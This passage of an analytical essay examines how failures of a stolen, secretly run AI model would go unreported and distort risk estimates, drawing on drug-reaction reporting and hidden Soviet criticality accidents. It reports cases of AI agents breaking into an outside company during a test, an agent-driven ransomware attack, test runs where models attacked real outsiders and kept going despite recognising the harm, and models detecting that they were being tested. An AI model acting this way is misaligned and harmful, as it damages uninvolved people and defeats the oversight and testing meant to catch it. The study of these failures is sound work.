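A secret operator's failure can become public if it harms outsiders, because the operator can't stop them from talking about it. If its agent deletes one of the group's own folders, nobody else hears about it, but if the agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital will investigate and may call in the police or a security firm. Nobody has publicly traced an incident to a stolen frontier model. The closest documented cases involve an attacker whose model outsiders could not identify, and a developer whose own agents broke into another company before the developer realised.

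### Failures inside the group's own systems

Only the group's staff are likely to see a failure that stays on its machines. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside ordinary private organisations may be underrepresented in the AI Incident Database. A secret group has no customers or auditors who might talk, so its internal failures should surface even less often.

A secret operator's failures could still become public if a member left and talked, somebody leaked documents, or police seized the group's computers. Any of these would probably expose the whole operation as well as the failures. Outsiders might therefore learn nothing for years and then hear about many failures at once. They would probably still miss the failures that the group never noticed, such as a detail that the model invented in a summary and the group's analysts believed.

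An internal failure can also affect outsiders unintentionally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. A secret operator might likewise not learn that its agent had escaped until the victim announced the intrusion.

### Failures that harm outsiders

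When an incident harms outsiders, many more people and institutions can speak publicly about it. Examples in Atherton's roundup of incidents from May to July 2026 include a Florida couple who received a fake picture of their missing puppy from scammers, an Egyptian court that reportedly convicted a man of blackmailing a relative, and Google, which accused a group of using its Gemini model to build phishing sites.

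These people can usually describe the harm, but they often don't know which model was involved. In the roundup, none of the first 25 scam incident titles names an underlying AI model, though two name a platform that scammers reportedly used. In the group on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, nine of the first ten titles name the product, usually ChatGPT. This is probably because a chatbot's user knows which product it was, and relatives or police can often find out. A scammer's victim only sees the fake picture or hears the fake voice, and a secret operator's victims would be in much the same position.

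### What the database records when nobody knows the model

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to name a developer only if a source establishes who it was. Editors may not infer that the developer was OpenAI or Anthropic from the style of the output, how widely people use a company's products, or business relationships. If the developer is unknown, editors can tag a general class that the sources support, such as "generative AI developers". They revise the tag if the developer becomes known.

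The security company Sysdig reported that in July 2026, an attacker it called JADEPUFFER used an AI agent to damage a production database and leave a ransom demand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1578* lists the technology's makers only as "large language model developers" and "AI agent system developers". The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), its monitor's entry on the same attack, does not name the model either.

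The original report doesn't name the model either. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, inferred that a language model had run the attack from the code it wrote, from how quickly it corrected its mistakes (in one case, it went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds), and from actions that made sense only if it had understood text on the target's machine. This is good evidence that the attacker used a language model, but any of several capable models might have done the same. Expel, another security company, disputes how independent the agent was. In its article *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), an analyst points out that a person still directed the agent.

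Clark could not see how the attacker had configured the agent, and he doesn't establish where the model ran. He says such an agent might run on stolen access to a hosted service, in which case a provider would have records of it. JADEPUFFER is therefore an example of uncertain attribution, but it is not evidence that anyone has run a stolen copy of a model.

The case also shows that outsiders can spot failures that the operator may have missed. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items but did not save the key, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note was a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation. Clark could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the attacker controlled that address. If it was a mistake, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The attacker could learn all this from Clark's report. A secret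 operator that harms outsiders may therefore get some outside scrutiny that its purely internal work would not.

Investigators can sometimes follow an operator from one attack to the next without identifying its model. Sysdig described a second JADEPUFFER attack on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026). The researchers recognised the attacker by the contact address in its ransom demand. They found a "materially upgraded toolkit", though nobody knows whether their first report prompted any of the changes.

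Incidents with different victims and no shared contact address are harder to connect when the model isn't named. The database groups a new incident with an earlier one as a "variant" only if both involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. When the system is unknown in either case, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer a looser link. The page for Incident 1578, for example, lists another AI-assisted extortion attack from July as a similar incident. If one stolen copy caused ten incidents, the database might contain ten separate cases with no sign that they shared a model.

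### What a provider can see

Anthropic could name the model used in an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 because the attackers had used Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted the campaign. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November.

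The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Identifying such customers is harder than identifying which model they used.

A provider's records can be very detailed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent. These are Anthropic's allegations about a competitor, but it could not have made them in such detail without its own records.

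If the GTG-1002 attackers had run a stolen copy of Claude, Anthropic would have had no such records. Each of the roughly 30 targets might have noticed an intrusion, but would have seen only its own part of the campaign. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers cannot trace a given case of misuse to its source.

The breach at Hugging Face shows how little even an expert victim can find out about the model without the provider's records. Hugging Face established that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the whole intrusion. But the company said it did not know which model had powered the agents, in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. It suggested either a hosted model whose refusals somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that, as of 20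 July, the company had not publicly identified the attacker or the kind of model.

The next day, OpenAI announced that the models had been running in its own test, which fitted neither possibility. By 27 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had named OpenAI in a report for security chiefs, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

| | GTG-1002's campaign | JADEPUFFER's first attack | Hugging Face breach |
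|---|---|---|---|
| Who first described it publicly | The model's provider | A security firm | The victim |
| Did they name the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Who had records of the model's use? | Anthropic | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Did anyone identify the model's developer later? | Already known | Not in either database's entry | Yes, after five days |

An attacker's methods may not help much in identifying the model. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attacker's speed and autonomy in the Hugging Face breach were new, but the individual steps were familiar. If a secret operator's agents had carried out the breach, only the operator would have had the records that identified the model, and it might still be unknown.

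### Two ways to get the attribution wrong

If a stolen copy harms a company and the incident becomes public, investigators may not connect the incident to any model. In that case, the developer gets no warning that its model can fail this way, and anyone assessing the model leaves the incident out.

Alternatively, investigators may recognise the model, perhaps because the agent named it in a message, and assume that the attacker was a customer of the developer's lawful service. The developer would then search for an account that never existed. Regulators might demand stricter checks on customers, which would not have prevented the incident. The hosted product would also get the blame for a failure that its filters might have stopped, and nobody would have discovered the theft.

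The AI Incident Database forbids editors to guess which model was involved in an incident. This makes false accusations less likely but leaves more incidents without a named model. The rule is sensible for a public record because a model trained on another model's answers may come to sound like it, and an editor who judged by style could accuse the wrong company. Anthropic says, for example, that Alibaba trained models on Claude's answers. The rule offers less protection if the source itself is mistaken.

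The best way to trace an unattributed incident to the stolen model would be to find the stolen weights. If police seized the group's computers, the developer could compare the files with its own, and the group's logs might link the copy to particular incidents. A former member's testimony would be weaker evidence, but it could tell investigators where to look. Investigators could also give several models the same task and compare their answers with the incident, but this evidence would be weaker still because related models may behave alike.

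If investigators had wrongly blamed the lawful service, the developer's records would be the most useful evidence. Complete logs with no matching activity would suggest the model had not run on the developer's service. So would behaviour typical of a version the developer had withdrawn. But a developer has an interest in denying responsibility, and Atherton and McGregor note that institutions' own documents can be "self-protective". An outside investigator should therefore check the logs.

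Even then, the lack of a match would not prove that anyone had stolen the model. The incident might involve a different model, the logs might have gaps, or another company might have been hosting the model lawfully.

### Whether the operator could report anonymously

A secret operator cannot report a failure openly, but it could publish an anonymous account, which the AI Incident Database might accept. Atherton and McGregor rank first-hand social media posts below official documents, independent reporting and specialist or local coverage. An editor can still base an incident record on such a post if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. The account would also have to pass the database's usual test for an incident.

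The database also accepts variants of known incidents that nobody has reported elsewhere. This would help a secret operator only if its failure closely resembled a recorded one and involved the same system. Such a report would be some evidence that the failure recurs, but readers would probably learn little from it.

Readers would have little reason to trust an anonymous account, because a hoaxer or someone who wanted to damage a developer's reputation could have invented it. Including dates, logs and details of the task would make the account more convincing, but would also make its author easier to identify.

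An anonymous account of an agent deleting files would be less useful if it left out the model's name, because it would only repeat a general lesson already public from William Baude's lost lecture notes. If the account named the model, most readers would probably assume that a customer had written it and blame the hosted service. They would still be right to suspect the model if the fault was in its weights. The developer might also search its logs for the event, find nothing, and wonder where the model had been running.

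The group itself would gain almost nothing. To get a diagnosis, it would have to stay in contact with investigators, and each exchange would add to the risk of exposure. In the earlier illustration, that risk added $1 million to the cost of a report. Even if anonymity made exposure a hundred times less likely, the added cost would still be $10,000. A purely self-interested group would report only if it expected at least that much in return.

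A single member of the group who had watched the model fail and thought it dangerous might want the operation to end, and would then not see its exposure as a drawback. An anonymous account, if one ever appears, seems more likely to come from such a person than from the group as a whole, although the personal risk could be severe.

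## What missing reports do to estimates of a model's risk

Failures of a secretly run copy will probably stay out of every estimate of the model's risk unless a member of the group running it talks or investigators find the group's computers. How badly this misleads people depends on what they want to know. A hospital that uses the model through the developer's service needs the failure rate of that service. A regulator may need to know how often any copy fails, including unreported copies.

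### Separating harm from use

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred:

failure rate = failures ÷ exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They warn that a raw count of incidents mixes the amount of use, the danger of each use and people's readiness to report. We can write this as a product:

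reports = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures reported

If the number of reports about a model doubles in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether people are using it twice as much, it has become twice as dangerous, or journalists are covering twice as many of its failures.

The count and the rate of harmful conversations can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

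These figures are rough and may be too high, because the researchers extended OpenAI's data to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured bad responses on especially challenging conversations. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, the researchers give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation did not.

Comparing two years can remove a bias that stays the same. If a database misses nine in ten failures each year, its count will still double when the true number doubles. But if somebody steals the model between the two years, the stolen copy's failures all go unreported and the bias changes.

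Deliberate harm is especially hard to measure because "attackers declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it. They could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. A secret operator hides both the model's failures and its hours of use, so an analyst would have neither of the numbers needed to calculate a failure rate.

### An invented example

Suppose a stolen model has the record below. All the numbers are invented, and we will assume that lawful users report every failure.

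| Use of the model | Failures | Hours | Failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, with safeguards | 20 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Secret, without safeguards | 10 | 50,000 | 20 |
| All copies | 30 | 1,050,000 | 2.86 |

The secret operator accounts for less than 5% of the hours but a third of the failures. The public sees a failure rate of 2, but the rate across all copies is 2.86.

The visible rate is still right for lawful use. A hospital that wants to know how often the developer's service fails should use 2, even if it learns about the secret operator. Using 2 is a mistake only if someone applies it to the model everywhere it runs.

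The size of that error depends on how much the secret operator uses its copy and how much more often the copy fails:

| Hours of secret use | Rate over all copies if the secret rate is 20 | Rate over all copies if the secret rate is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.09 | 2.99 |
| 50,000 | 2.86 | 11.4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 68 |

If the secret copy failed as often as the lawful service, the failure rate over all copies would be 2 no matter how many hours the group ran it. A small operation with a moderately higher failure rate would hardly change that average, but an estimate that leaves out the secret copy can be badly wrong if the operation is large or its copy is far more dangerous.

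Misattribution causes a different error. Suppose that five of the ten hidden failures become public and investigators blame the lawful service. The service then appears to have had 25 failures in 1,000,000 hours, or 2.5 per 100,000 hours, which is 25% too high. If investigators blame it for all ten, its rate appears to be 3 per 100,000 hours. That is higher than the true rate over all copies, because the calculation includes the secret operator's failures but not the hours that operator ran the model.

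With so few failures, chance matters as much as either error. An analyst who observes 20 failures would get a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per 100,000 hours, and so could not rule out a rate of 2.86. More data on lawful use would narrow the interval around 2, which would make the analyst more confident about the lawful service but add no information about the secret copy.

### Why safe hours may not count

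Some failures may appear only when the safeguards are gone. Suppose the hospital model that misreads units has a filter that rejects every tenfold overdose. After 1,000,000 hours, no patient has received an overdose.

If failures occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A million hours without a failure would therefore normally let us conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 per million hours, or 0.3 per 100,000.

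That limit applies to the model and the filter together. Without the filter, the same model might cause overdoses regularly. No overdose could have occurred in any of the million hours, so they count as zero exposure to this failure mode and set no upper limit on the rate for the model alone.

Testers could run the model without the filter, but they would need about 15,000 hours without a failure to exclude the invented example's rate of 20 per 100,000 hours. If they saw no failures in 10,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate would still be 30 per 100,000.

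The developer may know more than the public. If its filter logs every prescription it blocks, the developer can see how often the model makes the mistake. But the developer could not learn from those logs what a copy might write after retraining removed its refusals.

We don't know how much more often a real model would fail without its safeguards. OpenAI's product set-up had a hundredfold effect on break-ins in hacking tests, so the tenfold difference in the example is plausible for some failures, but that one result is weak evidence about errors in prescriptions.

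### Uniform and selective under-reporting

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. A trial may be too small or too short to reveal a rare or delayed reaction, so after a drug goes on sale, regulators rely partly on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected reactions.

Researchers who study reports of adverse drug reactions usually don't know how many people took the drug, so they can't calculate how often these reactions occur from the reports alone. Even a count of prescriptions wouldn't tell them how many people took it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug, or show for how long.

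One way round this is to compare reports with other reports. The reporting odds ratio is

reporting odds ratio = ad ÷ bc

where

- a is the number of reports that involve both the drug and the reaction of interest,
- b is the number that involve the drug but other reactions,
- c is the number that involve the reaction but other drugs, and
- d is the number that involve neither that drug nor that reaction.

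A ratio above 1 means that the reaction makes up a larger part of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Suppose that complete reporting of a drug and hair loss would give the numbers in the first row below, which are again invented:

| Reporting of the drug's reactions | a | b | c | d | ad ÷ bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | 160 | 100 | 800 | 2 |
| Half of all the drug's reports missing | 20 | 80 | 100 | 800 | 2 |
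| Half of its hair loss reports missing | 20 | 160 | 100 | 800 | 1 |
| Half of its other reports missing | 40 | 80 | 100 | 800 | 4 |

If half of all the drug's reports are missing, a and b both halve and the ratio stays at 2. If half of the hair loss reports are missing but none of the others are, the ratio falls to 1 and the warning disappears. If half of the other reports are missing but none of the hair loss reports are, hair loss looks twice as prominent as it should.

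*On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) proves this in general. The ratio stays the same if people under-report everything, one drug, one reaction, or any combination of these. Under-reporting one reaction with one particular drug distorts it. For example, doctors rarely report hair loss after chemotherapy, because they and their patients expect it. They report it more readily after terbinafine, which patients often take for a fungal nail infection, because hair loss seems a serious harm to accept for better-looking nails.

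Uniform under-reporting still does some damage because it leaves fewer reports. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, a study of American reports, counts a ratio as a signal only if it rests on at least three reports of the reaction with the drug and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1. The study calculates the interval as

exp[ln(ad ÷ bc) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

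With complete reporting, the interval in our example runs from about 1.3 to 3.0. If nine in ten of the drug's reports were missing, a would be 4 and b would be 16. The ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from about 0.7 to 6.1, and the drug would no longer pass the test.

Even a clear signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Van der Heijden and colleagues examined 9,822 Dutch reports on patients over 50 and found a ratio of 1.58 between diuretics and signs of heart failure. Doctors commonly prescribe diuretics to treat heart failure, so many of these patients may already have had the condition. Likewise, a model that security researchers favour could have an unusually large share of hacking incidents because of the work people give it.

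### How many reports go missing

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with more intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Among 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

More recent figures are of the same order, though less thorough. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* (2026) cites an estimate that people report only 5–10% of serious events, but does not measure the rate itself. According to the German study, no current estimates exist for Germany.

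Reporting rates differ widely between reactions, which an average doesn't show. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme, and an Australian hospital that had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The two studies covered different systems, but the Canadian one shows that even serious reactions can go mostly unreported.

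Some failures go unreported because nobody recognises them, and others because the people who recognise them keep quiet. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey in which 38% of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported the suspected reactions they knew of. Most of those who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had recognised a reaction.

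Reporting also changes over time. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* says that reports can rise after publicity about a reaction, and that they often increase soon after a drug's launch and then decline. If people lose interest in old AI models in the same way, fewer new public reports would appear about the version the group stole while it was still running its copy.

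### What kind of gap a secret operator leaves

A secret operator reports none of its failures. To the public, this amounts to uniform under-reporting only if the secret copy fails in the same mix of ways as the lawful service.

We can test this on the invented model. Suppose that 2 of the 20 lawful failures were break-ins, in which an agent entered someone else's computer system without permission. Of the 10 secret failures, 8 were break-ins. Other models have produced 100 reports of break-ins and 900 of other failures. Putting the model in the drug's place and break-ins in the reaction's place gives:

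| Failures included | Break-ins (a) | Other failures (b) | ad ÷ bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Lawful use only | 2 | 18 | 1 |

The public would conclude that the model is no more prone to break-ins than its competitors. If only 1 of the 10 secret failures had been a break-in, the ratio would have been 1 with or without them. The missing reports distort the ratio because the secret failures are a different mix from the reported ones. A copy without safeguards is likely to produce a different mix, because safeguards stop some types of failure more effectively than others.

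An analyst could instead try to put an upper limit on the risk. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* describes when reports make this possible. One condition is that people report the reaction being studied more fully than the drug's other adverse events. According to the paper, this should hold for serious reactions. A stolen model could easily violate the condition, because its worst failures might occur mainly in the secret operator's copy, which nobody reports on.

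Pharmaceutical companies have also had reasons to distort the record. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. Regulators could question those companies because they knew which ones sold the drugs, but they would not know whom to question about a model run by a secret operator.

### The case that one silent operator matters little

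One could object that the public record is already so incomplete that one more silent group makes no practical difference. Chatbots responded badly to people at risk of self-harm in an estimated 4 million conversations in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. The comparison is loose, because most of those conversations would not have led to a recorded injury and some entries covered many conversations. Even so, the database clearly contains only a tiny part of what happened.

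The invented example supports the same argument if we drop the assumption that lawful users report everything. If 94% of their failures went unreported, as in the median drug study, the visible rate would be 0.12 per 100,000 hours instead of 2, which is too low by a factor of about 17. Leaving out the secret operator makes the rate over all copies too low by a factor of only 1.4. An analyst with limited time would do better to persuade lawful users to report more than to focus on a secret operator who might not exist.

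Testers can also recreate some of the secret operator's conditions by running a model without the developer's filters and counting what happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

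In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things it had left behind, so the actions were not separate incidents. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary use or for use by a secret operator.

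AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, where the agents could not harm anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 invented scenarios, again without the filters. They measured how often each model carried an attack on an uninvolved party to its last stage:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
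| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These test results are better evidence of how often the models fail in these ways than a secret operator's incident reports would be, because the testers knew which version they were running, which safeguards were off and how many runs had gone well. A secret operator's report would add one failure to the count and probably leave out how much the model had been used.

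An assessor also should not apply a current model's rate to an older stolen copy, because the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by a factor of 200 in this test, despite their nearly identical names.

### What tests may miss

Drug regulators would not rely on trials alone, even though trials have known doses and patient numbers. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that trials have trouble detecting rare reactions, delayed reactions, and reactions in groups such as the elderly or people taking several drugs. Tests of a model have similar gaps, and a secret operator's use of the model might fall into several at once.

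If a model fails 20 times per 100,000 hours on average, 1,000 hours of testing would have an 82% chance of producing no failure, while a group that ran its copy for 50,000 hours would expect ten. Some behaviour may also get worse during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it wrongly claimed that a real outsider was a simulated part of the exercise. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and they think it might have made such claims at a higher rate in longer tests.

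A test of what a model says can miss what it does over many steps. Mythos 5 continued its attacks in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that continuing would harm real people. Five of the other six models in that experiment often did the same, so a short questionnaire would have made these models look safer than they were.

**Altered weights.** AISI switched off filters that ran outside the models but tested the weights as the developers supplied them. A secret operator might retrain its copy to remove refusals or make it better at a particular job, which could have unintended side effects. Testers can retrain a model too, and should try the most likely changes, but they can't know which changes the operator made.

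All AISI's scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far the findings extend to other work. If a state body used a stolen copy for something unusual, such as summarising intercepted letters in a rare dialect, testers might never think to check for the errors the model would make.

Obstacles in a test can also hide a model's tendency to attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical difficulties, not the harm the attack would do. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the test, and it might carry out an attack in a setting with fewer obstacles.

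Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the fall from 60% to nearly zero reflects better behaviour and how much better recognition of tests. A secret operator's ordinary work would give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test.

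Assessors would probably learn far more about how often common failures occur from tests and better reporting by lawful users than from the secret operator's records. Those records would matter most for a failure that appears only after months of use, with altered weights or on an unusual task. A single report of such a failure could prompt testers to check for it when they might not otherwise know to look.

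An assessor can make missing reports less misleading by stating what each rate covers. "Two failures per 100,000 hours of the hosted service with its filters on" remains true whether or not somebody has stolen the model. Without the words about the service and its filters, readers may apply the rate to copies that nobody has measured. If a theft is possible, the assessor can add a range of assumptions about secret use, as in the invented example, and show which conclusions change. Nobody could check those assumptions until the hidden failures came to light, and some nuclear accidents stayed hidden for decades.

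## Nuclear accidents that stayed secret for decades

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, which begins when too much uranium or plutonium collects in too compact a shape. The splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone within a few metres.

American researchers have published reviews of these accidents since 1960. The Soviet Union also had many, but the reviews did not include them until 2000, when American and Russian specialists wrote a new edition together. Comparing the editions shows how much was missing from the public record when one side could read it, and may have, but contributed nothing.

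### Three editions of one list

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described 34 accidents. A 1989 version with the same title (Stratton and Smith) extended the list to 41, and *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) brought it to 60.

Thirty-eight of those 60 accidents happened in experiments or research reactors, where staff meant to bring material close to a chain reaction or start one. The other 22 happened in process plants, where workers dissolve, purify and shape uranium and plutonium, and a chain reaction should never occur. The process plants are the better comparison for an organisation that uses a model for ordinary work.

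| Edition | United States | United Kingdom | Soviet Union or Russia | Japan | Process-plant accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1989 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2000 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 22 |

Stratton sorts accidents by the material involved, so the first row counts those in his list that later editions place in process plants.

Of the final 22 accidents, 16 had already happened by the 1967 edition, which lacked 10 of them (63%). The 1989 edition lacked 12 of 20 (60%). All the missing ones were Soviet. The earliest happened in March 1953 and took 47 years to appear in the review. If we also count accidents that had not happened yet, the 1967 edition lacked 16 of the 22 (73%) and the 1989 edition lacked 14 (64%).

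The gap also distorted the mix of accidents. In 1989, the list lacked 60% of the process-plant accidents but only 14% (5 of 37) of those in experiments and research reactors. Process plants therefore seemed to account for a fifth of all accidents when the true share was over a third.

The two earlier editions did include one Soviet accident, dated "1953 or 1954". McLaughlin and colleagues removed it after concluding that the original source described some other kind of radiation exposure. That entry had been the only Soviet case available to Western readers apart from Chernobyl, which the 1989 edition covers in an appendix.

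Even the final list may be incomplete. McLaughlin and colleagues believe it covers every clear process-plant accident in the four countries, but it can include only accidents that somebody recognised. In the 1953 case, at the Mayak plant in the Urals, an operator saw plutonium solution foaming in a vessel and felt that the vessel was hot. Neither he nor his colleague had any training in criticality, and they decided not to report what had happened. The plant investigated only because the operator fell ill two days later, so with a smaller dose the accident might have left no record.

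### What the Soviet accidents changed

From 1957 to 1965, the Soviet Union had nine process-plant accidents and the United States had six. A reader of the public list would have counted only six of these 15 accidents, so the true number was 2.5 times the apparent one.

The rate in each country was much less surprising. McLaughlin and colleagues put it at about one accident a year in both countries around 1960, and about one every ten years afterwards. An analyst in 1967 who assumed that Soviet plants were about as accident-prone as American ones would have been roughly right, but nobody could have confirmed it at the time. The reviews don't include how much material each country processed, so we still can't tell which country handled its material more safely.

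By 1989, process-plant accidents had killed seven people, but the public list included only the two American deaths. All three survivors who had lost limbs were Soviet workers.

"No new physical phenomena were observed," the reviewers write of the new cases, and in their reconstructions they found no physical features that set one country's accidents apart from another's. Most of the Soviet accidents followed a pattern that Western engineers already knew, in which liquid containing uranium or plutonium collected in a vessel that was too wide. A narrow vessel lets more neutrons escape, so a solution that is safe in a thin pipe can start a chain reaction in a drum. This had happened at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1958, when uranium solution leaked through a valve and drained into a 55-gallon drum.

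All eight process-plant accidents in the 1989 edition involved liquids, but one Soviet accident involved solid plutonium. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, a worker asked a colleague to move some plutonium ingots for him and did not check what the colleague had done. The colleague had moved the wrong ingot and left two in one container. The worker then mistook two more ingots for different ones and added them to the same container, which now held four when only one was permitted. He lost both arms up to the elbows. Physicists already knew that solid plutonium could cause such an accident, because Los Alamos had had two during experiments in 1945 and 1946. But a plant manager who relied on the public list of process accidents would have found no example involving solids.

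McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that "All accidents have been dominated by design, managerial, and operational failures." They found that every accident had several causes and that equipment failure was at most a minor one. A careful reader could have drawn most of their lessons from the Western cases alone, including the need for narrow vessels, clear written instructions and prompt evacuation.

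The reviewers base at least one lesson on a Soviet accident. They advise managers to encourage staff to report problems, and to put learning ahead of punishment. At Mayak in December 1968, a shift supervisor found too much plutonium in a tank and had two operators remove some of the liquid with improvised equipment. One of them poured it into an unsuitable vessel and set off a chain reaction, and he lost both legs and a hand as a result.

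After everyone evacuated, the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving the area and went back in alone. He seems to have tried to move the vessel or empty it down a drain, which set off a stronger burst. He died about a month later. The reviewers blame a supervisor's "excessive concern" with correcting a process before management found out. A secret operator's staff could be under the same pressure to hide a failure from their leaders.

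The secret accidents, once disclosed, mainly added examples and deaths to the public record. They slightly widened the range of known causes and hardly changed the accident rate an analyst would have estimated for a single country.

### Whether Soviet plants learned from the published accidents

Soviet specialists could probably have read the Western reviews, since two earlier versions of Stratton's 1967 report had appeared, one in a 1960 book and the other in the proceedings of a European symposium in 1961. But the 2000 edition's account of the process accidents doesn't indicate whether anyone at the Soviet plants read them.

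Soviet plants repeated accidents that Western reports had already described. At Los Alamos in December 1958, a layer of organic solvent rich in plutonium was floating on a water-based solution in a tank. An operator switched on a stirrer, which briefly made the layer thick enough for a chain reaction, and the radiation killed him. Solvent that had built up unnoticed also contributed to accidents at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1963 and at Mayak in 1968.

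The repeated Soviet accidents are very weak evidence of whether Soviet engineers had read about Los Alamos, because an accident can recur even when people have read about the earlier one. Much the same thing happened in 1970 at Windscale, in Britain, where solvent trapped in a vessel had been drawing plutonium out of each batch that passed through. The British had three published versions of the review to learn from. Soviet secrecy did deprive Windscale of two further warnings, though nobody can say whether they would have helped.

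In a second example, two workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, died in 1999 after pouring uranium solution into a tank 450 millimetres wide. A worker in Rhode Island had died in 1964 after pouring concentrated uranium solution into a tank 457 millimetres wide. The American accident had been in the public record for decades, but the Japanese plant's licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. Publishing a failure does little for people who think it could not happen to them, as some of the studies of learning from others' failures also suggest.

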